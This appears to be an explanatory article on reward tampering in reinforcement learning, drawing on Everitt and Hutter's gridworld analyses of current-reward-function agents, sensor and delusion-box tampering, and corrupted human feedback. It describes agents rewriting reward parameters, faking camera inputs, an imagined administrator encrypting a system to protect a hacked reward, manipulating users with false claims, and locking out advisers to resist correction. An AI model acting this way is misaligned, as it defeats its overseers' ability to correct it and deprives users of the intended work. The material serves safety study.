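# What current-reward-function optimization leaves open to tampering: observations, sensors and human feedback

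## How reward is computed, and what current-reward-function optimization protects

Reinforcement learning is a method of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward at each step. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as it can over an episode. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses these numbers and hopes that the agent can get a high total only by doing the intended task.

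An agent with enough influence over its surroundings could get high reward without doing its job by changing whatever computes the reward. Researchers call this reward tampering. *Current-reward-function optimization* is a design that removes one motive for it. At each decision, the agent predicts the futures its actions could lead to and scores them all with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by installing a more generous one. Everitt and Hutter (2019) worked out the theory of this design in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, along with the ways an agent could still get undeserved reward under it.

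### The parts of a reward process

Suppose a robot's user wants diamonds in a goal area. A camera films the area, and a program counts the diamonds in the image and outputs the reward. If that program is a trained model rather than hand-written code, it was trained on people's ratings of the robot's earlier behaviour, and new ratings may continue to update it. The camera, the program and any ratings together make up the *reward process*. The *implemented reward function* is the program that computes reward at a given time. It stands in for the *intended reward function*, which would reward exactly the task the user wants done and usually doesn't exist as code.

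An agent can corrupt such a process in three places. It can rewrite the program to reward rocks as well as diamonds (*reward function tampering*). It can leave the program unchanged and hold a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera (*input tampering*, or RF-input tampering in Everitt and Hutter's paper). Or it can influence people to give ratings that train the program to give higher rewards (*feedback tampering*).

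An agent can get undeserved reward without tampering. Suppose the reward program gives a robot one point each time a diamond enters the goal area. The robot could collect points all day by carrying a single diamond in and out. Everitt and Hutter call this reward gaming. The robot exploits a mistake in the designer's rule but leaves the reward process unchanged, whereas tampering changes the objective to fit the world as it already is. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves in the game. An agent that used the bug to redefine the score would be tampering.

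Whether a change counts as tampering also depends on who starts it. A user who notices the in-and-out trick and edits the program is correcting it, even if a tampering agent would have edited the same line. A good design therefore has to discourage the agent's edit while still allowing the user's, which is harder than preventing everyone from editing the program.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter's running example is a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent moves about and pushes objects. The board holds one diamond, three rocks and a goal area. Two further squares contain the parameters of the reward function, $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$. Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and it flips when the agent stands on its square. At every time step $t$ the reward is

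$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks. The starting parameters, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, express that correctly, so any failure in this example comes from the agent's access to the parameters, not from a badly specified reward.

An agent that pushes the diamond into the goal area and stops there earns 1 per step. If it also pushed a rock in, it would earn 1 − 1 = 0. But if it first walks over the rock parameter's square, both parameters become +1, and the diamond and the rock together earn 2. Each further rock adds more reward. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximizes the reward it will actually receive, therefore does best with both parameters at +1 and everything it can move in the goal area. The detour takes a few steps, but unless the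 episode is very short, the higher reward per step makes up for them.

In a real system, the parameters would be values in a computer's memory, and the agent would need skill to reach them. Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator with a carefully written reward function that covers both the performance and the integrity of the system. While examining a suspicious process, the administrator finds a variable that perfectly tracks its reward. It changes the variable, and its reward jumps far beyond the normal range. It then starts to encrypt the system with its own secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again.

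Everitt and Hutter do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to protect it indefinitely, since a more capable agent will find more ways around a defence. They look instead for a way to change what the agent maximizes, so that greater skill at breaking in gives it no extra reason to do so.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

To find out which designs have the problem, Everitt and Hutter draw each one as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose nodes are the agent's decisions, chance events and rewards. An arrow into a chance event or a reward means that the node it comes from can influence it, while an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

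Write $S_t$ for the positions of the agent and the objects at time $t$, $A_t$ for the agent's action and $\Theta_t$ for the two parameters together. In the gridworld, two sorts of path lead from the first action to later reward:

- $A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow R_2$: the agent moves objects, and the new positions bring reward.
- $A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow R_2$: the agent flips a parameter, and the same positions bring a different reward.

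The user would like all the reward to come by way of the objects. The path through $\Theta_2$ is reward function tampering.

An *instrumental goal* is an event that the agent can cause and that raises the reward it is maximizing. The agent can influence only variables downstream of its decisions in the graph, and influencing them can raise a reward only if they are upstream of it. So a variable can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a directed path from an action to a reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks. Because opinions lie on a path from decision to reward, the designers have reason to worry that the system will polarise people to make their clicks more predictable.

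There is an exception, and much of the later argument depends on it. Suppose a robot switches on a lamp to find out which of two objects is the diamond, and the camera image affects reward only by way of the robot's own next action. The robot then has a reason to make the image clear. It has no reason to make the image show a diamond where there is none, because a misleading image would only spoil its next choice. In general, if every path from a variable to reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent can only want the variable to be more informative. (Once the same image also feeds the reward function, there is a path around the robot's actions and the exception no longer applies.)

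A missing path in these diagrams proves that an instrumental goal is absent, but an existing path doesn't prove that the goal is present, because the arrows carry no numbers. If the reward function already gave the maximum for every possible state, the path through $\Theta_2$ would still be there, but the agent would gain nothing by using it. Everitt and colleagues proved that the graph alone cannot provide a stronger test for diagrams with a single decision, because wherever the path exists, some set of probabilities that fits the graph produces the instrumental goal. Choosing a whole policy in advance counts as a single decision. The result applies less directly to an agent whose reward function may change halfway, and Everitt and Hutter model that agent's successive decisions as if different agents made them.

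### Scoring the future with the present function

At time $k$, in an episode that ends at time $m$, a standard agent picks its action to maximize the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

Each future state gets its score from the parameters that will be in force when that state arrives. A current-reward-function agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

instead. Only a subscript has changed. Here $k$ is the time of the decision, so one and the same set of parameters scores every future the agent considers. At the next step the agent decides afresh, with whatever parameters it then has.

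The plan that earned the most reward before was to flip the rock parameter and push the diamond and a rock into the goal area. The standard agent counts 2 per step for this result. The current-reward-function agent scores the same positions with its current parameters, +1 for the diamond and −1 for the rock, and gets 0. Pushing in only the diamond scores 1, so it does that instead. Flipping the parameter is still just as easy, but it no longer improves the score.

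In the diagram, the rewards that $A_1$ maximizes depend on $\Theta_1$ and not on $\Theta_2$, so the path $A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow R_2$ no longer exists. The agent would still score higher if $\Theta_1$ gave higher rewards, but $\Theta_1$ comes before $A_1$, so no action can change it.

Everitt and Hutter find little difference between optimizing the current reward function and always optimizing the initial one. An agent that uses its initial reward function has to store it in memory, and in practice it optimizes whatever that memory currently contains.

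The new objective leaves open what the agent assumes about its later decisions. If its reward parameters change halfway through an episode, the agent may push rocks into the goal area before the change and haul them out afterward. This is called time-inconsistency (TI). A *TI-considering* agent predicts how a changed reward function would change its later actions, and scores the outcome with the present function. It avoids the rock parameter's square because the change would lead it to collect rocks, which the present function scores at −1 each. For the same reason, it has an incentive to stop its user from correcting the function. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as though all its later actions will serve the present function, whatever happens to the parameters. It has no incentive to obstruct a correction, but it will also walk across a parameter square if the shortest route leads there.

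In the TI-considering agent's diagram, one path through the parameters survives, $A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R_3$. It passes through a later action, but the exception for information does not apply, because $A_2$ may optimize a different reward function and so counts as another agent's decision. This agent gains by keeping $\Theta_2$ as it is, and changing it to give higher rewards would work against the agent. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if $A_2$ will optimize the reward function given by $\Theta_1$, whatever $\Theta_2$ is. Knowing $\Theta_2$ then doesn't help it choose $A_2$, so the arrow between them drops out, and no path leads from $\Theta_2$ to the rewards that $A_1$ maximizes.

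That argument needs three assumptions, each of which removes one way for $\Theta_2$ to matter:

- The reward function is *private*. Nothing else in the world reacts to it, so it affects later states only through what the agent does.
- It is *uninformative* about the world. Otherwise the agent could learn something useful by inspecting it, and the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ would have to stay.
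- Rewards depend *only on states*, here the positions of the agent and the objects. If the present function also took later parameter values as input, it could itself pay the agent to change them.

All three hold in the gridworld, but they can fail elsewhere. For instance, when programs can read one another's source code, a program may need to rewrite its own reward function to strike a good bargain.

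### Why the agent must be able to query the reward function

The agent must be able to run the reward function on states it has never visited so that it can score imagined futures. Everitt and Hutter call this query access. It is often easy to provide because the reward function is usually already a computer program, though the program's input has to match the way the agent represents the world. In the gridworld, providing query access means giving the agent the reward formula and telling it which two squares hold the parameters.

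Many agents plan in a way that looks almost the same as current-reward-function optimization. They learn from experience to predict how the world will respond to their actions, but they also learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received, and they choose the plan with the highest predicted total. If such an agent happens to cross the rock parameter's square a few times, rocks in the goal area bring +1 afterwards, and an accurate model learns this pattern. The model correctly predicts that flipping the parameter and pushing in both objects will bring a reward of 2 per step, so the agent follows that plan, even though the current reward function still returns 0 for the same positions. Planning with a model therefore doesn't prevent tampering by itself, and better reward predictions make the problem worse because they help the agent find tampering that increases the reward it receives.

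In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter compared a standard agent with a current-reward-function agent. They used a gridworld based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which words on the board state the rules and the player can push the words around. The initial rule rewarded collecting diamonds, but the board had more rocks than diamonds. The standard agent quickly discovered that it could push the reward word so that collecting rocks earned reward. The current-reward-function agent did not move the word. The standard agent received more reward but collected far fewer diamonds.

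The agent in that experiment learned two value functions instead of planning with a model. One estimated how many rocks it could go on to collect, and the other how many diamonds. The agent followed whichever matched the rule then on the board, so if it pushed the word by accident, it switched to rocks. This is easy with two possible rules, but a real reward function could change in countless ways, and training a separate value function for each soon becomes impractical. Everitt and colleagues thought that most model-based agents would be fairly easy to convert to the new objective, but that agents without a model might be harder.

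### From the Gödel machine to a chess program

Everitt and Hutter credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. Before making a rewrite, the program must prove that switching to the new code yields more utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search, as measured by its current utility function, which plays the role of a reward function. The program may even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. A function that gives everything the maximum score would generally fail that test, because a program running it would stop pursuing what the old function measures. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking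 Mitigation in RL* (2026), which builds the principle into a practical learning agent, also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bill Hibbard and Roman Yampolskiy for versions of it from the early 2010s.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) provided proofs about the different kinds of agent. Its example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A "hedonistic" agent, which corresponds to the standard agent, scores the future with its future utility function. It can do no better than type the command, because utility cannot exceed 1 per step and the command gives the largest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor per step. An "ignorant" agent, the forerunner of the TI-ignoring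 agent, is indifferent to the command and might type it by accident. A "realistic" agent, the forerunner of the TI-considering agent, does not type it, because its present utility function still counts wins and its future self would play worse chess if it were satisfied with any position.

The theorem covers only the utility function, not the processes that supply its inputs. Everitt and colleagues note that the realistic agent may still alter the chessboard program so that it gives high reward for games the agent is not winning. The Gödel machine has the same limitation. In Schmidhuber's typical version, the utility is the expected sum of reward inputs, which come from outside the machine. A machine that found a way to feed itself those inputs would satisfy its original utility function without changing it.

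## Fake diamonds on the camera: corrupting what the reward function sees

The reward formula in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld used the true number of diamonds in the goal area. A real reward program doesn't have that number and must calculate the reward from a camera image, a sensor reading or a log entry. To study this gap, Everitt and Hutter built a second version of the gridworld, in which the program reads only what a camera shows and the agent can interfere with the camera.

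### Four squares and a handful of pictures

The board holds one diamond, one rock and a goal area. The agent's camera shows just four squares, up and to the right of where the agent stands, and the reward program reads the same image. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Visiting one special square adds a fake diamond to a square of the image, and visiting another adds a fake rock. Everitt and Hutter compare the fakes to little pictures that the agent tapes to part of its lens. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, but if it tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

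The user wants the agent to push the real diamond into the goal area and stop there, which gives a reward of 1 per step. But the agent can instead leave the diamond where it is, visit the fake-diamond square four times and then walk to the goal area. If the goal area fills the view, the program counts four diamonds and gives a reward of 4 per step, although the goal area is empty.

Collecting pictures takes time. Suppose pushing in the diamond takes 3 steps, while taping on four pictures and walking to the goal area takes 12. In an episode of $m$ steps, the agent gets $m - 3$ points with the real diamond and $4(m - 12)$ with the fakes. The two are equal at $m = 15$, and the agent gets more with the fakes in any longer episode. Over 100 steps, it gets 352 points with the fakes and 97 with the real diamond.

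Now give the same board to a current-reward-function agent. A standard agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(O_t; \Theta_t),$$

where $O_t$ is the image at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward parameters, as before. The current-reward-function agent puts $\Theta_k$, the parameters at the time of its decision, in place of $\Theta_t$. But nothing on this board changes the parameters. $\Theta_t$ equals $\Theta_k$ at every step, so the two sums give every plan the same score, and both agents tape on the pictures. The frozen program counts diamonds in images, and the future with four pictures on the lens has four diamonds in the image.

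For comparison, suppose the board also had a square that makes the program count rocks as well as diamonds. The scores per step would then be:

| Plan | Diamonds really in the goal area | Standard agent's score | Current-reward-function agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push in the diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Make the program count rocks, then push in the diamond and the rock | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tape on four pictures and face the goal area | 0 | 4 | 4 |

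Freezing the program takes away the gain from rewriting it and leaves the gain from the pictures untouched.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, explain that the standard agent simulates the evaluations it will receive, while the current-reward-function agent simulates the future and evaluates it with its current reward function. The standard agent can get undeserved reward by corrupting the image, the program or the number that the program outputs, because all three affect the evaluation it predicts. The current-reward-function agent can do so only by corrupting the image. They call this a significant reduction, but one open route may be as harmful as three, because in the examples they collected, the shortcut removes almost all of the agent's reason to do its task, whichever part of the process it corrupts. The theorem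 of Everitt and colleagues leaves the same route open to the chess-playing agent, which keeps its utility function but may still tamper with the chessboard program.

### What counts as corrupting the input

To put the camera into the model, Everitt and Hutter add an *observation function*:

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t).$$

Here $S_t$ contains the features of the world that matter to the task, such as where the diamond is, and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how those features produce the image. In the gridworld, $\Theta^O_t$ records which parts of the lens have pictures on them. The causal influence diagram now has two kinds of path from the agent's first action to its next reward:

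- $A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow O_2 \rightarrow R_2$: the agent moves the diamond, and the image shows the diamond in its new place.
- $A_1 \rightarrow \Theta^O_2 \rightarrow O_2 \rightarrow R_2$: the agent tapes on a picture, and the image shows a diamond that isn't there.

Current-reward-function optimization removes the path through later reward parameters but leaves the path through $\Theta^O_2$ open. The agent gains by using this open path here, because it gets a reward of 4 instead of 1. The open path alone would not prove that.

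Not every change in $\Theta^O_t$ is tampering. A robot that turns its head changes which parts of the room produce the image, and its designer expected that. Everitt and Hutter say an agent tampers with the input when it changes the relation between the task-relevant features and the input beyond the *intended range of variation*. This range includes clean, working cameras pointing in various directions, but not a lens covered in pictures of diamonds.

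A photograph held in front of the lens is harder to classify, because the camera still records whatever is in front of it. The agent has not changed the relation between the whole world and the image, which is why the definition mentions only task-relevant features. Everitt and Hutter describe the relation between these features and the input, somewhat loosely, as the effect that changing a feature would have on the input a moment later. If somebody took the diamond out of the goal area, it would disappear from the image if the view were clear, but the image would stay the same with the photograph in place. The photograph counts as tampering because it has broken the link between diamonds and image, even though nobody touched the camera.

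The word "intended" leaves some cases hard to classify. In one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Their 2018 report classifies the bug as an error in the observation function, while their later paper classifies the same example as input tampering. In another example from 2018, a vacuum-cleaning robot that gets reward for seeing no dirt simply points its sensors at a clean part of the room. Whether that is tampering depends on whether the designer meant to let the robot look away from the dirt, and the designer may never have thought about it. The agent has the same reason to act in each case, regardless of how the behavior is classified.

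Input tampering also overlaps with reward gaming. The program counts diamonds in an image, so it rewards an image full of diamonds even when the goal area is empty. The agent exploits this flaw without editing the program, which is why Everitt and Hutter describe input tampering as a special variety of gaming. By contrast, the robot that carries one diamond in and out of the goal area all day is gaming its program in the ordinary way, because its camera images are accurate but the program gives too much reward for what happened.

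### The delusion box

The idea goes back to 2011. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device they called the *delusion box*, which sits between an agent and the rest of its environment and can replace everything the agent observes. At each step the environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t).$$

The agent's action $a_t$ has two parts. One acts on the environment in the usual way, and the other is a program for the box to run. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can then program it to output anything.

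Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealized agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use such a box. One is a reinforcement learning agent, whose observation includes a reward between 0 and 1. It programs the box to replace every reward with 1. The agent might not be sure at first that the box exists, and Ring and Orseau worked out how sure it has to be. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than $P \cdot 1$ per step. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even if the agent earns full reward whenever there is no box. So the agent will use the box, at the latest, once

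$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent needs to be about 67% sure, and if it brings 0.9, about 91% sure. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch but does not prevent it, because an agent that explores its surroundings can keep gathering evidence that the box is real.

Their *goal-seeking* agent is closer to the current-reward-function agent. Its fixed utility function gives 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal and 0 otherwise, and the value of reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. The agent never rewrites this function, but the goal is defined in terms of observations, so the agent has the box output the shortest string of observations that satisfies it. If the fake string takes 3 steps and the real task takes 8, the agent will use the box once it gives the box's existence a probability above $2^{3-8}$,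 or about 3%.

The *prediction-seeking* agent, which gets utility for correctly guessing its next observation, has the box output something monotonous. Only the *knowledge-seeking* agent mostly leaves the box alone, because it gets utility for ruling out hypotheses about its environment, and observations it wrote itself rule out very few. But this agent has no interest in diamonds themselves. It resists the box because it wants true information for its own sake, whereas a user with a job to be done wants an agent that uses true information to do that job.

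In the same year, Daniel Dewey proposed *observation-utility maximizers*, which can seem to solve the problem. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain them by imagining that the agent contains a box that issues rewards. The agent uses the current box to evaluate the predicted outcomes of its plans, so, like a current-reward-function agent, it has no reason to hack the box. Demski and Garrabrant write that the wireheading problem (an agent seizing control of its own reward) vanishes for such agents.

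The incentive to tamper with the utility function itself vanishes, but whether the agent has an incentive to tamper with the function's inputs depends on what those inputs include. The utility function of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent takes in only observations, so it gives fake observations the same utility as real ones that match them exactly. Dewey's function also takes in the agent's actions. In the delusion-box model, those actions include the program that the agent gives to the box, so the function could assign no utility whenever the box does anything other than pass observations through. Everitt and colleagues say the main advantage of utility functions over an incoming reward signal is that the designer can make the goal depend on the agent's actions.

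### One camera or two

In the gridworld, the agent and the reward program use the same camera, so every picture that fools the program also covers something the agent might need to see. Everitt and Hutter infer this tradeoff from the diagram. The image affects reward directly, which gives the agent a reason to fake it. It also affects the agent's next action and, through that action, later reward ($O_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow R_3$), which gives the agent a reason to keep the image informative. This second reason weakens the incentive to tamper.

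The second reason no longer applies if the reward program has its own camera. A robot with one camera on its head and another on the wall can cover the wall camera with a photograph and still see where it is going. A separate sensor out of the agent's sight is a natural precaution, and it makes tampering harder if the agent can't reach the sensor. But if the agent can reach it, the agent can corrupt it without losing any of its own vision.

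Ring and Orseau's agents differ in the same way. The reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as a separate part of each observation, so it can use the box to change only the reward and still get accurate information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to use the box to replace their observations of the world, so they lose that information.

The risk of blindness does little to hold the agent back in the gridworld. An agent that knows the board can reach the goal area from memory with all four squares of its view covered, and it doesn't need to see anything once it is there. Ring and Orseau considered a harder case, in which the environment can alter or delete the agent's code. The goal-seeking agent then has to keep watching for threats, which conflicts with filling its view with fakes. They thought it would probably either pursue its goal in the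 real environment or first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. So a shared camera protects the user only while the agent still needs to see, and it may give the agent a reason to remove that need.

### Why not freeze the camera as well?

If the trouble comes from a future observation function, the obvious repair is to treat it as current-reward-function optimization treats the reward function. The agent would score each future as the *present* camera would show it:

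$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R\big(O(S_t; \Theta^O_k); \Theta_k\big).$$

This works in the gridworld. The lens has no pictures on it at the start, so the agent would score the four-picture plan by what an unobstructed camera would record, which is no diamonds in the goal area. That plan would score 0, while putting the real diamond there would score 1.

Everitt and Hutter discuss this repair and agree that it would solve the problem in principle, but they don't recommend it. The reward function is a program, so the agent can run it on any image, including one that no camera has ever taken. The observation function is a physical process rather than a program, and it depends on light, lenses, walls and whatever is in front of the camera. Its input is a state of the world, and the agent can't run it on an imaginary state to see what image would result. It is also highly complex and mostly outside the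 designer's control.

Having the agent learn a model of the camera and then freezing that model does not remove the incentive to hold a photograph of diamonds in front of the lens. A good physical model of the camera correctly predicts that the photograph will produce an image of diamonds. The designer needs to freeze the relation between real diamonds and the image under normal conditions, which requires telling the agent which objects in the world are diamonds and which are viewing conditions. The frozen relation must also allow for ordinary camera movements, or the agent will score every future as though the camera could never turn. Meeting these requirements takes some internal account of where the diamonds really are. It would be simpler to compute the reward directly from that account, which is the idea behind belief-based reward.

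### Rewarding the whole record

There is another way to use the reward function that the agent already has. So far the program has looked at one image at a time. A *history-based* reward function takes in everything the agent has observed and done up to the present:

$$R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_t, A_t; \Theta_t).$$

An image of four diamonds looks the same whether or not the diamonds are real, but the moves that led to it differ. In the gridworld, the agent can do its job by going one step up, then to the right, and stopping. A history-based reward function could reward only an agent that has made exactly those moves. An agent that headed towards the fake-diamond square would lose its reward at the first wrong step, and no later observation could restore it.

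The argument works for any task that some deterministic policy $\pi$ performs reliably. A deterministic policy is a rule that assigns one next action to each possible history. At each step, the reward function can return 1 if all the agent's actions so far match those $\pi$ would have taken, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the maximum reward by following $\pi$ and less if it ever departs from it. Since $\pi$ does the task without tampering, so does an agent that maximizes this reward.

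Leike, Krueger, Everitt and colleagues (2018) give a more general version in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They define a reward function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to the set of all histories in which it behaves as the user intends. They use this to show that a suitable reward function exists, but note that a trained reward model might be too small to represent it, need too much data to learn it, or generalize wrongly from the data it gets. The agent trained on that model might also fail to match the intended histories closely enough.

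The condition that a reliable policy exists is weak, but it can fail. If the diamond might start in either of two places and no observation reveals which, no policy is guaranteed to move it to the goal. In a random or unfamiliar environment, a reliable policy can exist only if the observations carry some information about the task.

The larger weakness is that a designer who could write down $\pi$ would not need the reward function, because it would be easier to program the robot to follow $\pi$ directly. People use reinforcement learning because they can recognize a finished job without knowing the best way to do it. They want the agent to search for efficient ways, and a reward function that accepts only one way leaves it nothing to search for.

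A designer could try something in between, such as a function that counts diamonds in the image but gives no reward if the record shows a visit to the fake-diamond square. That would be enough for the gridworld, where the agent's starting position and moves show every square it has visited, but it blocks only one known route. A robot in a real building could use photographs, mirrors, a bug in the image software or something nobody has thought of, and the function would have to recognize each of them from a record the agent has already begun to corrupt.

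History-based reward does not stop an agent from rewriting the reward program either. As Everitt and Hutter point out, the original function cannot punish anything once another function has replaced it. A standard agent could give up reward for the few steps it takes to reach the program, install one that always pays the maximum, and come out ahead. But the two designs fit together. An agent that maximizes

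$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_t, A_t; \Theta_k)$$

scores the entire record, including its own tampering, with the function it has now. Replacing the function gains it nothing, and faking the image gains it nothing either, provided that the present function can tell from the record that the image is a fake.

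## The expert and the fool: corrupting human feedback

In both gridworlds so far, the designer wrote the reward function. For many real tasks nobody knows how to write a good one, so designers train one on human feedback, often while the agent is working. People can then correct the function when the agent finds a silly way to score well, but the agent also gets a chance to tamper with the feedback.

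Everitt and Hutter collected examples, most of them imaginary. In some, the agent takes over the channel that carries the feedback. One robot learns from a button on its head and finds that it can press the button by banging its head against a wall. A city's AI administrator, which learns what residents want through a website, discovers it can submit unlimited preferences itself and soon approves all its own actions. In other examples, the agent manipulates the person giving the feedback. A robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds tells its user that people who ask for rocks will live in luxury in the afterlife, then asks the user which they would like.

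A version of the rocks-and-diamonds board models the problem with two advisers, an *expert* and a *fool*. The user may want diamonds, rocks, both or neither, and the agent has to ask. The expert answers truthfully. The fool is happy with anything, so the fool's answer sets both reward parameters to +1. A program called the *reward model* turns the answers into a reward function, and it treats both advisers as equally reliable. The agent usually gets more reward by asking the fool and then pushing everything into the goal area.

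### Two actions, two advisers

An appendix to the August 2019 version of the paper removes the board and reduces this to a model small enough to solve by hand. The agent takes two actions, and each time it can try for a diamond, collect a rock, ask the expert or ask the fool. A try for a diamond succeeds with probability 0.25, while collecting a rock always succeeds. The user wants either diamonds or rocks, the expert says which, and the fool always says "rock". The agent gets 1 point each time it collects whatever the latest feedback named, and nothing for asking.

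The episode begins at the expert. Suppose the user wants diamonds, so the expert has just said "diamond". Everitt and Hutter compare two plans:

- Try for a diamond twice. The expected reward is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.
- Ask the fool, then collect a rock. The first action earns 0. The latest feedback is then "rock", so the second earns 1, for a total of 1.

A standard agent adds up the reward it will actually receive, so it asks the fool. The user gets a rock and no diamonds. If the user had wanted rocks, there would have been no problem, because the agent could have collected two rocks for 2 points straight away.

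A TI-ignoring agent scores both plans with its current reward function, which the expert's answer produced. That function assigns no reward to rocks, whatever the fool says later. The diamond plan still scores 0.5, but the plan with the fool scores 0, so the agent tries for diamonds. The appendix has no figure for a TI-considering agent, but such an agent would also score the fool's plan at 0, because it can predict collecting a rock after listening to the fool.

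The short episode makes the standard agent's temptation look smaller than it would usually be. With $n$ actions and a probability $p$ of finding a diamond on each try, honest work earns $pn$ and the fool's plan earns $n - 1$, so the standard agent prefers the fool whenever

$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

With ten actions and the original probability of 0.25, the expected total reward is 2.5 for honest work and 9 for corrupting the feedback. Honest work would yield more only if diamonds turned up on more than 90% of tries.

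*Value learners & wireheading* describes the same risk more generally. If a learning agent scores its actions with the utility function it expects to have later, it has a reason to influence the people who change that function. Scoring with the present function gave the right answer in the example, but that function was already correct because the example began with the expert.

### Starting with the fool

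If the same episode begins at the fool, the user still wants diamonds but the first feedback is "rock", so the current function rewards the wrong thing. Everitt and Hutter give no figures for this start, so the following ones come from applying their rules and probabilities to it.

All three kinds of agent value collecting two rocks at 2. They differ in how they value asking the expert first:

- A standard agent expects the expert to say "diamond". It would then have one try for a diamond, worth 0.25.
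- A TI-considering agent also expects to try for a diamond after asking. It scores that try with its present function, which gives nothing for diamonds, so asking the expert is worth 0.
- A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will go on collecting rocks whatever the expert says. Asking uses up one action and leaves one for a rock, so it is worth 1.

Every agent therefore collects rocks, and the user gets nothing. Current-reward-function optimization removes the agent's incentive to seek false feedback, but doesn't give it an incentive to seek true feedback.

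The TI-considering agent loses 2 points by visiting the expert, one for the wasted action and one for the rock that its corrected successor would not collect. The agent would dislike the visit even if it didn't know what the user wanted. With even odds that the expert would say "rock", the visit would be worth 0.5, still far short of 2. The TI-ignoring agent loses only the point for the wasted action. It neither avoids the expert nor seeks the expert out.

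The difference matters more when the advisers come to the agent. Suppose the agent has ten actions, and an adviser at the door will come in and speak just after the first one. The agent can prevent this by spending its first action on locking the door. There is nobody else to ask. If the visitor is the expert, the current function wrongly rewards rocks, and if the visitor is the fool, it correctly rewards diamonds. The same rules then give these values:

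| Visitor | Standard agent | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent | Diamonds the user can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | open 3.25, locked 9 | open 1, locked 9 | open 10, locked 9 | open 2.25, locked 0 |
| Fool | open 9.25, locked 2.25 | open 0.25, locked 2.25 | open 2.5, locked 2.25 | open 0.25, locked 2.25 |

The standard agent locks out the expert and lets in the fool, which is the worst choice both times. The TI-considering agent locks out both. The TI-ignoring agent never locks the door, because locking it takes an action and the agent expects it to change nothing else. Neither of the two current-reward-function agents distinguishes good advice from bad. To do so, an agent would need some idea of how far to trust each adviser, a problem that uninfluenceable learning addresses.

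### When false feedback can still do harm

A TI-considering agent still has an incentive to tamper with feedback. It resists new feedback for the same reason it resists any other correction, not to obtain a more generous reward function.

When a designer supplies a finished reward function, an agent that protects it from accidents has some appeal, and Everitt and Hutter saw advantages in both kinds of agent. When the function is still being trained, they found the choice much easier and preferred the TI-ignoring agent. The drawback, shown in the fool's row of the table, is losing the TI-considering agent's protection of a correct function from bad advice. But people keep giving feedback because they expect the function to be wrong in places, and an agent that fixes its function in place will mostly preserve mistakes, especially early in training.

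A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to tamper with feedback, but it can still receive false feedback by accident. If the shortest way to the diamonds leads past the fool, the agent will take it. The fool says "rock", the reward model updates the function, and from then on the agent collects rocks. The user is no better off than if the agent had gone to the fool on purpose.

The robot may also destroy the user's means of correcting it. Suppose the user gives ratings at a terminal in the robot's path. The robot has no incentive either to destroy the terminal or to go around it, because its plans ignore future ratings. For the same reason, it won't repair the terminal if something else breaks it. Without the terminal, the user can't correct this mistake as they could have corrected any earlier one, including the fool's.

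Feedback can also be uncorrupted but come too late. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. Its current reward function gives a point for every diamond. The agent understands its user well enough to predict that a million diamonds will be plenty, that more will do harm, and that the user will then change the reward function. It starts the process anyway, because the current function gives as much reward for the second million diamonds as for the first.

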